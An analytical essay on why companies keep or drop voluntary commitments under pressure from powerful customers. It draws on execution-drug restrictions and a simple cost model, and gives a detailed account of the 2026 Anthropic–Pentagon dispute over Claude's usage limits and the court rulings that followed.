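# Which voluntary corporate commitments survive pressure from powerful customers

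## What survival means and why a firm gives in

Companies sometimes make public promises that the law does not require, such as a drug maker's refusal to supply prisons with execution drugs or a technology company's refusal to build weapons. These promises become hard to keep when a large customer or investor asks the company to set them aside. Pfizer announced in May 2016 that it would block sales of its products for use in executions (Dyer, *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*, 2016), and eighteen months later it was asking states to return the stock they still held (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections*, 2017). In February 2025, by contrast, Google deleted its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). Companies in technology, defense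 and pharmaceuticals have kept some promises of this kind and abandoned others, and the question is which features of the promises explain the difference.

### Commitments, customers and outcomes

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do or refrain from something when no law requires it to. This excludes promises to obey the law. It also excludes internal rules that nobody outside the company knows about, because outsiders can't hold the company to them. Expressions of attitude are harder to classify. MSD's *The Use of Medicine in Capital Punishment* (2026) states that the company is "strongly opposed to any potential use of our products for capital punishment", which, taken alone, describes what the company thinks. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pfizer statement indicates it will limit distribution of medications* includes Pfizer's 2016 requirement that government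 purchasers certify that they will use the drugs only for prescribed patient care. That requirement describes conduct, which an outsider has some chance of checking.

A powerful customer is a buyer, usually a government, that could badly hurt the seller by withdrawing its business or punishing the seller. Share of sales is only a rough guide to this power. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, judge how critical a resource is by whether the organization could keep functioning without it, or without the market for its output. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, explains that a resource can be critical by this test even if it makes up a very small part of the organization's needs. A government contract worth a few percent of revenue may be critical if, for instance, other buyers take it as proof that the product is safe to use.

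Customers press a firm by threatening to buy less or nothing. Investors press it by voting on shareholder proposals, choosing directors or selling shares, and they may want the opposite of what a customer wants. In January 2016, Pfizer faced a shareholder proposal for a report on how it would find and fix flaws in the distribution controls meant to keep its drugs out of executions. Pfizer (2016) argued that it could leave the proposal out because the matter was ordinary business. The investor wanted a stricter promise, while the states, as buyers, wanted a looser one.

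Legal compulsion differs from both. When a statute or a court orders a company to supply a product, refusal is an offense, so whether the company keeps its promise is poor evidence of how firm the promise was. The distinction is harder to draw when the customer is a government, because the state that buys the product can also regulate, investigate or blacklist the seller. As a working rule, pressure counts as customer pressure, however harsh, if the company could lawfully have refused.

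A commitment survives if the company still affirms and follows it after a customer or investor has pressed the company to drop it. Each case has one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the company does | Bearing on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Follows the commitment in full after pressure | Survived |
| Narrowed | Cuts the commitment back or reinterprets it | Only the remaining part survived |
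| Dropped | Withdraws the commitment openly | Did not survive |
| Lapsed | Silently stops reporting on it or following it | Did not survive, even if the text is still on the website |
| Untested | Has never faced pressure to give it up | None |

Much of the available evidence concerns whether companies fulfill their commitments, which is a broader question than whether those commitments survive pressure from a customer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023, based on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83.3%. On the commitment to secure model weights (the files that make up a trained AI system), the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company could score zero because it did nothing or because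 it had not published what it did, and either could happen without any customer pressure. Scores like these show how seriously companies take a promise without such pressure, but a company with a perfect score could still give in to the first demand from a large buyer.

### The selection problem

Most companies probably never hear from a customer who wants a particular promise broken. A list of promises still in force mixes these untested commitments with ones that companies have kept under pressure. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies make 100 commitments, customers press them to drop 20, and they keep 8 of those 20. If the other 80 also remain in force, 88% of all the commitments survive, but the survival rate under pressure is only 40%.

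A second distortion arises before any customer is involved, because companies choose what to promise and can be expected to choose what they think will be cheap. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) analyzes this problem in treaties between states. It responds to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties, with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper gives the example of a school board member who wants to show that cutting the music budget did no harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier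 music.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, each side punishes cheating by suspending the deal for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threatened suspension of only two periods to hold. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and even a threat to end cooperation forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that deep ones would hold.

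The argument is about states and applies to companies only by analogy, but the analogy probably understates the difficulty. A state has to negotiate its treaty with another party that wants concessions, while a company usually writes its promise alone. It can promise not to make a product it never planned to make, or not to sell to a customer it never expected to have, and keep its word for decades. The depth of a corporate commitment is the difference between what the company promised and what it would have done anyway, so a record of kept promises means little without an estimate of that difference.

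There is also a bias in the other direction. Customers choose whom to press, and a buyer who expects a flat refusal may not ask. Some commitments therefore go untested because they are strong, and weak ones are overrepresented among those that come under pressure. The two biases may not cancel out. The practical response is to look first at cases where the demand is documented and the firm had something real to lose by refusing, and to treat longer lists of promises with suspicion.

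### A model of the decision

Pfeffer and Salancik describe many ways an organization can yield to outside demands or avoid them. Nienhüser points out that they illustrate these responses with examples but do not derive the conditions for choosing one over another. A simple model, constructed for this comparison, can fill part of that gap. None of the works discussed here contains the model, but each supports at least one of its terms.

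Suppose a customer asks a company to break a commitment and threatens consequences if it refuses. The expected cost of keeping the promise is

K = q(M + P)

where M is the profit on the business that the customer would withdraw, P is the cost to the company of any punishment beyond that business, and q is the chance that the customer carries out the threat. The expected cost of breaking the promise is

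B = d(A + W + L)

where d is the chance that people outside notice the breach, A is the loss of other custom and of reputation, W is the cost of losing staff who object, and L is legal liability. One more term, V, is the worth that the company's leaders place on the principle itself, in the same units of money. The company keeps its word if K is less than B + V.

The cases below use invented numbers, in millions of dollars, to show how the parts interact. In the first, the customer is likely to leave, the business at stake is modest, the breach would be easy to see, and the leaders have no attachment to the principle.

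| Case | K | B + V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, M = 40, P = 0; d = 0.9, A + W + L = 50, V = 0 | 32 | 45 | Kept |
| The same, but the customer adds a punishment of P = 200 | 192 | 45 | Broken |
| As in the first case, but vague wording cuts d to 0.3 | 32 | 15 | Broken |

The company in the first case keeps its promise out of plain self-interest. Nothing about its character changes in the other two.

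If the other numbers stay the same, any punishment above 16.25 is enough to break this promise. That is well under half the profit on the contract. With a punishment of 200, the firm gives in even if there is only a one-in-five chance that the customer will act on the threat, because K is still 48 and B is 45. Public anger would have to grow a lot to make up the difference, since doubling A + W + L to 100 raises B only to 90. For the leaders to hold out, V, the value they place on the principle, would have to be more than 147 in the second case but only just over 17 in the third.

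Vague wording affects the other side of the inequality by lowering d. The promise in the first case holds as long as d stays above 0.64. Below that, a company can give in to an ordinary commercial request, even without a threat of punishment, because too few people could tell that it had broken the promise. d depends on the commitment's specificity and on public attention. Specificity is how exactly the text states what it forbids or requires, so that an outsider could tell whether the company has broken it. Public attention is how many people outside the company know of the commitment and would notice a breach. d may be low even for a precise promise if nobody remembers it, or for a famous one if nobody can interpret it.

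### What the customer can take away

The terms on the left come mainly from resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik set out in their 1978 book. Its central idea is that organizations tend to do what is asked of them by whoever controls the resources they need. Two of the book's own studies bear closely on M. In one, Israeli managers said how much return they would give up to invest in a government-created development area. The larger the government's share of a firm's sales, the more return they were willing to give up. The other concerned how American defense contractors responded to women seeking employment when affirmative action law applied. Contractors more dependent on government business gave more positive replies.

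These findings are correlations, and the second study mixes a customer's influence with the force of law. Still, the response varied with dependence on government sales under the same law, which suggests that the customer's influence mattered. Both studies support the claim that M affects behavior, but neither involved a company going back on a public promise, so they don't show how far M can lead a company to act against its declared position.

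Later reviewers disagree about how well the evidence supports the wider theory. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) examined every article that cited the book in 29 journals between 1978 and 2011, and found that the great majority cited it only as a customary reference for power or resources. Where researchers derived hypotheses from it, mostly about mergers, alliances and boards of directors, the results largely supported them. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) cautions that the book's evidence on mergers and shared directors came from whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for any single firm. This is a reason to treat M as a tendency to check case by case.

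The theory's notion of power comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson. In Davis and Cobb's summary, one party has power over another when it controls something the other values and cannot get elsewhere. Whether a customer can get something elsewhere depends on replaceability, meaning how easily it can get the same thing from another supplier. Two firms can also depend on each other. In Davis and Cobb's example, General Motors needed Fisher Body because nobody else made car bodies in volume, and Fisher needed General Motors because it bought most of what Fisher made.

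Replaceability mostly acts through q. A buyer with several other suppliers loses little by walking away, so its threat to leave is believable and q is close to one. A buyer with no alternative would hurt itself by leaving, and Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a person who threatens mutual harm often has no reason to go through with it once the threat has failed. Being hard to replace therefore lowers the risk to M, and the seller can discount a threat to cancel. It may also raise P, because a buyer who cannot leave has more reason to try to change the seller's mind with other kinds of punishment.

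Schelling's essay also helps explain how the scope of a negotiation affects P. Two countries negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars can reach a different result if one of them threatens a purely punitive tariff on something else, but the threat is useless if the negotiators have no authority to discuss anything except cheese and cars. A private buyer can normally raise few issues outside the contract, so P is often zero in ordinary commerce. When the customer is a state that can bring licensing, investigations or the seller's other customers into a contract dispute, P can be much larger than M.

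Sellers can also make themselves vulnerable in advance. Williamson (1983) observed in *Credible Commitments* that credible commitments and credible threats both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialized investments. Such an investment can serve as a hostage, something valuable that a party puts at risk to make its word believable. A company that builds a plant or a secure facility for one customer gives that customer a hostage. The investment reassures the buyer that the seller will perform the contract, but it also leaves the seller with more to lose if a promise to the public later conflicts with that contract.

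### What makes breaking a promise expensive

Schelling's main subject was how people gain by limiting their own choices. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows of the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A corporate commitment can work the same way on a customer, who has no reason to press a company if it can see that giving in would cost the company more than the contract is worth.

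Schelling saw that the bet has a weakness, because the seller can find the third party and pay him a little to call it off. Commitments are firmer when the people who hold them are hard to reach or too numerous to bargain with. A promise to the general public looks strong in this respect, since no customer can buy out millions of people, but a member of the public usually has no contract with the company and so cannot easily sue it, which leaves L near zero. Schelling noted that a corporation's legal "right" to be sued is valuable because it lets the corporation make promises that others will believe. A company that writes its commitment into contracts with particular partners gains this credibility, but it also creates a small group of people who can release it from the commitment.

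Where L is small, a commitment has to rely on reputation. Schelling considered the pledge of reputation a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one, but he said it requires that outsiders can see both the original position and the final result. The other party will therefore try to keep outsiders from seeing the negotiation. When a company negotiates confidentially with a government buyer, the secrecy lowers d and so weakens the company's promise, whatever its wording.

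Vagueness does similar damage. Schelling wrote that visible loopholes weaken a commitment, and that someone who has decided to concede looks for a way to reinterpret the original position so that the concession appears consistent with it. Companies narrow their commitments in this way. An open withdrawal is a breach that everyone can see, so d is near one. Reinterpreting the text may give the customer most of what it wanted while keeping d low, so a company under pressure will usually prefer narrowing or silence to a public retreat if the text allows it. Which of the three it chooses depends at least as much on the wording as on the strength of the pressure.

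The cost A can change during a dispute. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modeled international crises as contests in which leaders who back down incur "audience costs", a penalty from their own public that grows the longer the confrontation has been public. In his model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and the observable balance of military power has no direct effect once the crisis has begun. Applied to companies, this suggests that A is small during the first private conversation and large after the firm has spent weeks defending its promise in the press.

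This calls for caution, because searches of the record of crises since 1945 have found hardly any clear cases of audience costs. Leaders avoid making threats that plainly commit them, and publics appear to care more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader's deeds match earlier words. Companies likewise have a motive to avoid plain language, and customers who never minded the forbidden use are unlikely to punish a company for permitting it. A is therefore probably large only where the public objects to the act itself.

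Pfeffer and Salancik add, as Wry and colleagues point out, that social approval matters to an organization mainly when those who grant it also control information or material resources that the organization values. Disapproval from people who neither buy from a company nor supply it does little harm. This is one argument for separating W from A. Skilled employees control something the company needs every day, and a threat to leave from engineers whom rivals would hire at once puts more pressure on it than a much larger number of signatures on a petition. Employees may also notice a breach long before anyone outside does, which the formula's single d doesn't capture.

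Resource dependence theorists would expect V to be small. Pfeffer and Salancik held that circumstances explain far more of what organizations do than their leaders' wishes do, and that those who control resources use their power to influence who gets the top jobs. V belongs to particular leaders, so it can change as soon as investors replace them.

### What the model leaves out

The inequality treats a demand as a single event, which probably makes giving in look more attractive than it is. Nienhüser notes that an organization that complies once makes further demands more likely, because others take the first success as a sign that the next attempt will succeed. The customer knows about the concession even if nobody else does, so this cost does not depend on d. In the third case of the table, a further demand with an expected cost of 20 would raise the cost of breaking the commitment from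 15 to 35. Refusing costs 32, so a far-sighted company would keep its commitment.

The formula also assumes that managers know the numbers, but they work with guesses, and Pfeffer and Salancik stress how selectively managers perceive their surroundings. An executive who spends every week with the government sales team may have a vivid idea of M and almost none of W. Expected values also mislead when P is large enough to destroy the company, since most boards would pay a lot to avoid even a small chance of ruin. The terms also affect one another. A harsh public punishment raises K, but it also draws attention to the dispute, which raises d and perhaps A. Wry and colleagues argue that the most neglected insight in the 1978 book is that organizations face several powerful parties whose demands conflict, and that satisfying one limits what the organization can do for the rest. K and B add up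 those parties' claims only crudely, and they ignore what competitors do, which can change q for everyone in the market.

The model does not cover whether keeping the promise achieves anything, which again depends on how replaceable the company is. If the buyer can go elsewhere at little extra cost, the company gives up M and the practice it objected to continues with another supplier. By May 2016, according to Dyer, all 25 makers of FDA-approved potential execution drugs had said they opposed that use. States kept looking for drugs. Tennessee used pentobarbital in its failed attempt to execute Christa Pike, and several other states have used it too, according to ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026). Pentobarbital is not among the thirteen products that Pfizer was restricting in 2017. In November 2026 Tennessee was trying to stop Pike's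 lawyers from inspecting the drug, arguing that this would reveal its supplier, as Newsday reported in *Tennessee seeks to block Christa Pike's attorneys from inspecting drug* (2026).

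## How a government buyer applies pressure: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can punish a supplier in ways that a private customer can't, but most of its negotiations are confidential, so outsiders rarely learn what it threatened. The 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, is an exception. Lawsuits in two courts made public the emails, the ultimatum and an official's memorandum justifying the punishment. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had ruled out two uses and refused to allow them.

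### The contract and its two limits

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

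The usage policy for this work was looser than Anthropic's commercial policy and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In the federal appeals court ruling *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that autonomous warfare could involve Claude identifying a military target, determining that the conditions for an attack hold and launching the strike independently. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

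In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two of the restrictions. It had therefore already loosened its usage policy at a customer's request before the public dispute began, and only the two remaining limits were fully tested in that dispute.

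Between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended the limit on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake would be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Better models could remove the first objection, but the second would last until the law changed. Amodei also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

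### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

On January 9, 2026, during these talks, Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the buyer use a product for anything the law allows and overrides the seller's own limits. The instruction needed no special legal power, because a buyer can choose its terms. But a company that kept its own limits now stood to lose all future AI business with the Pentagon, so M, the profit at stake, was no longer the profit on one deal. The instruction also limited what the Pentagon's negotiators could concede, much as a bet limited what Schelling's house buyer could offer, because an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted a public order from the secretary.

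Both sides then took their positions to the public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons in democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. The press quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Fearon's model of international crises would predict what followed, because each week of publicity made it more embarrassing for either side to back down.

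The US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 added to the distrust. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic itself put into the record media reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software company, about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the punishments began that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

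Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

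The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet national defense needs, such as by making companies fill government orders first. Hegseth never carried out his threat to invoke it, so no court has decided whether it can force a company to supply an AI model on terms the company rejects. Unlike a boycott, invoking the act would have taken away Anthropic's option to refuse, replacing customer pressure with legal compulsion. A company that expects to be compelled may see no point in giving up a contract to defend a limit it will lose anyway. It may also prefer being compelled to agreeing, because it can then tell the public that it never agreed.

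The two threats contradict each other. A supply-chain risk designation implies that a product is too dangerous for government systems, while invoking the Defense Production Act implies that it is essential to national security. Lin later took the contradiction as evidence that officials did not believe their own security rationale. The threats make more sense as bargaining, since either measure would have left Anthropic worse off than quietly losing a contract.

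Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The punishments and the laws behind them

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within days, agencies including the State Department, the Treasury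 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut off Claude.

Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from covered government systems. Hegseth relied on two laws, which differ in whom they cover and what counts as a risk.

Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces applies to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. Congress wrote it after becoming concerned that global supply chains exposed the department's networks to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that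 less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. According to Katsas's D.C. Circuit opinion, it concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product to deny or disrupt its function. The act lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and bar its own contractors from using the supplier's products in their work for the agency. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but the agency head can postpone both if national security is urgently at stake. Only the D.C. Circuit can review such an exclusion, so Anthropic had to bring one case in Washington and another in California.

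| Tool | What it does | Legal basis | Cost to the supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" instruction, January 9 | Requires the clause in all Pentagon AI contracts | A buyer's freedom to set terms | M, on present and future contracts | In force |
| Defense Production Act, threatened February 24 | Would compel supply without the limits | 1950 statute | Loss of the choice to refuse | Never invoked |
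| Presidential ban, February 27 | Stops all federal agencies from using Claude | The president cited no statute | P: other agencies' business | Lin stopped agencies from enforcing it |
| Order to contractors, February 27 | Forbids military suppliers any business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | P: private customers | Lin held it unlawful |
| Section 3252 designation, March 3 | Excludes Claude from national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | M, and P through subcontracts | Lin set it aside |
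| 2018 act designation, March 3 | Excludes Claude from the department's systems and its contractors' work on them | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | M, and P through subcontracts | D.C. Circuit upheld it |

### How the cost spread beyond the contract

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the department by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If "multiple" means at least two, the threatened loss in 2026 was at least ten times the contract's maximum value.

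That is the company's own estimate, which it gave to the court when asking for protection. The full measures lasted less than four weeks before Lin suspended them on March 26, so nobody knows what they would have cost. The government offered no competing figure, but it pointed to news stories from April and June about Anthropic's growing revenue. Lin gave these little weight because the growth came after her injunction.

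The evidence that customers reacted is firmer than the estimate of how much they would have spent. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts about the measures. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which was not involved in the dispute over weapons and surveillance.

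Much of the damage came from uncertainty about how far the measures reached. Amodei (2026) wrote on March 5 that the designation covered Claude only when customers used it as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Anthropic had reason to reassure customers in public and to stress the harm in court, but the two accounts are compatible. Just Security's *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* pointed out soon after the announcement that Hegseth had presented the decision as final, although there was no sign that the department had put it into effect. Law firms meanwhile warned clients about the designation's possible reach and suggested that contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic, and contractors that depend on Pentagon work have little to gain from testing an order's limits.

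The same caution returned after the department won in the D.C. Circuit. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider, among other steps, whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, though the designation does not require them to stop.

The model of a firm's decision therefore needs a term for the courts. If s is the share of the punishment that a company expects to survive a legal challenge, the expected cost of refusing is

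K = q(M + sP)

Suppose M is $200 million, P is $2 billion, and the customer is certain to act, so q is 1. Both dollar figures are revenue, so they overstate the lost profit, but they show the relative sizes. If the whole punishment stands, refusing costs $2.2 billion. If courts strike down nine-tenths of it, refusing costs $400 million. A company that puts the total cost of giving in, B + V, at $1 billion (an invented figure) would refuse only if it expected courts to strike down more than 60 percent of the punishment.

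Anthropic had to decide on February 26 without knowing s. It told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which suggests that its leaders valued the principle itself highly. They may also have expected the threats to fail in court or thought the government was bluffing, and we can't tell from their public statements how much each consideration mattered.

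### How replaceable Claude was

Hegseth was right that the Pentagon had other vendors. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break, and in May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with seven other suppliers. With that many alternatives, q is close to 1.

Other facts suggest that Claude was harder to replace than Hegseth acknowledged. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove it. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos around that time.

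The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon could replace Claude as a general tool within months but still wanted Anthropic's best models. That would help explain why it did more than cancel the contract, since punishment might get the company to resume negotiations. Another motive was to deter other suppliers. Lin thought officials meant to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors.

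### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in California on March 9, and Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

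The main dispute was over motive. Lin relied heavily on what the officials had written. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the four-page memorandum that was the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk was rising partly because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". No one at the department had called the two limits a security risk in the two years they had been in force. If Lin is right, publicity had a drawback that the model leaves out, because it gave this customer another reason to punish the company.

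The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures against a company that refused without public comment. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have spared Anthropic the punishment. If that had been clear in February, the threat would have given Anthropic no reason to sign. But the lawyers made the argument during the litigation, and at the February meeting Hegseth had presented the punishment as the consequence of refusing to sign.

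Lin also held that the designation did not meet the requirements of section 3252. Congress aimed that section at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Officials had not explained why milder measures would not be enough. Department rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He did so one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the order to contractors. Anthropic lost on its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to issue the ban.

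None of this protects the contract. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her remedy still allows it to end its contracts lawfully. Her ruling therefore removes most of P but does not change M.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington were less receptive from the start. In April they declined to pause the designation under the 2018 act. They weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic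 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On September 25 Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority read "manipulate" in the 2018 act to cover any supplier who shapes a product in a way that denies the user a function. Katsas wrote that whether the act applies "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains its values into Claude, and the company's restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users wanted.

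Anthropic answered that it has no back door or remote off switch. The majority replied that the company can still shape each new version, and that the department can't rely on models "trapped in amber". It also allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" without first examining every contractor's use of Claude. It found that any error in not giving advance notice was harmless, because the department sent its reasons on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and refused to reverse its decision on June 3.

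Bot Mutiny reported that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252. The two courts disagreed, however, about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which relies on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a share of a $200 million contract in 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and punished the company only when the talks failed. The majority concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that its advocacy played no part.

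The timeline fits the majority's account well, while the officials' language fits Lin's. Both motives may have played a part, because the refusal was public and Amodei explained it on political grounds. For a company with a similar promise, the majority's reasoning is more worrying than Lin's. The company is free to argue for limits, but if it insists on them in a contract, it risks an exclusion that extends to its business with other contractors.

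Henderson thought the majority had stretched the 2018 act. She took the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", as a sign that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA made a related complaint that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

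On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in effect until the court does so.

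### Whether a supplier may limit lawful military uses

Whether a company should set such limits at all is separate from the statutory and constitutional questions the courts decided, and the Pentagon has a serious case on it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that filed a brief for the government, argued that a company may decline military business but should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove the officials who direct a war but not a company's executives. If every AI vendor also set its own limits, commanders would have to know which uses each vendor forbids for each model, and a phrase such as "mass surveillance" could mean something different in each contract.

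In his account of a December 4 meeting, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have to ask a company for permission.

Anthropic's supporters reply that a seller who declines to supply something is not making policy. A buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere, and Lawfare published the argument that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". The Pentagon had also accepted these two limits for years, so Anthropic was not surprising it with new conditions during military operations. The reply is weaker when the customer depends on the product. The freedom to buy elsewhere helps a military less if it needs six months to switch, and a supplier that knows this has some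 of the power the Pentagon complained about. Amodei's offer to help with a transition partly addressed that concern.

The claim that elected governments set the rules also leaves open what should happen when the rules are out of date. If AI makes possible surveillance that Congress never considered, "lawful" may include practices that voters have not approved. A defender of the Pentagon can answer that Congress should then change the law and that companies should not act before it does. But Anthropic's refusal does not stop Congress from acting or the Pentagon from buying a competing model. The objection that a company is dictating policy would be strongest if no other supplier could do the job. It is much weaker when seven other suppliers are under agreement, though their availability also means that Anthropic's refusal does less to prevent the uses it objects to.

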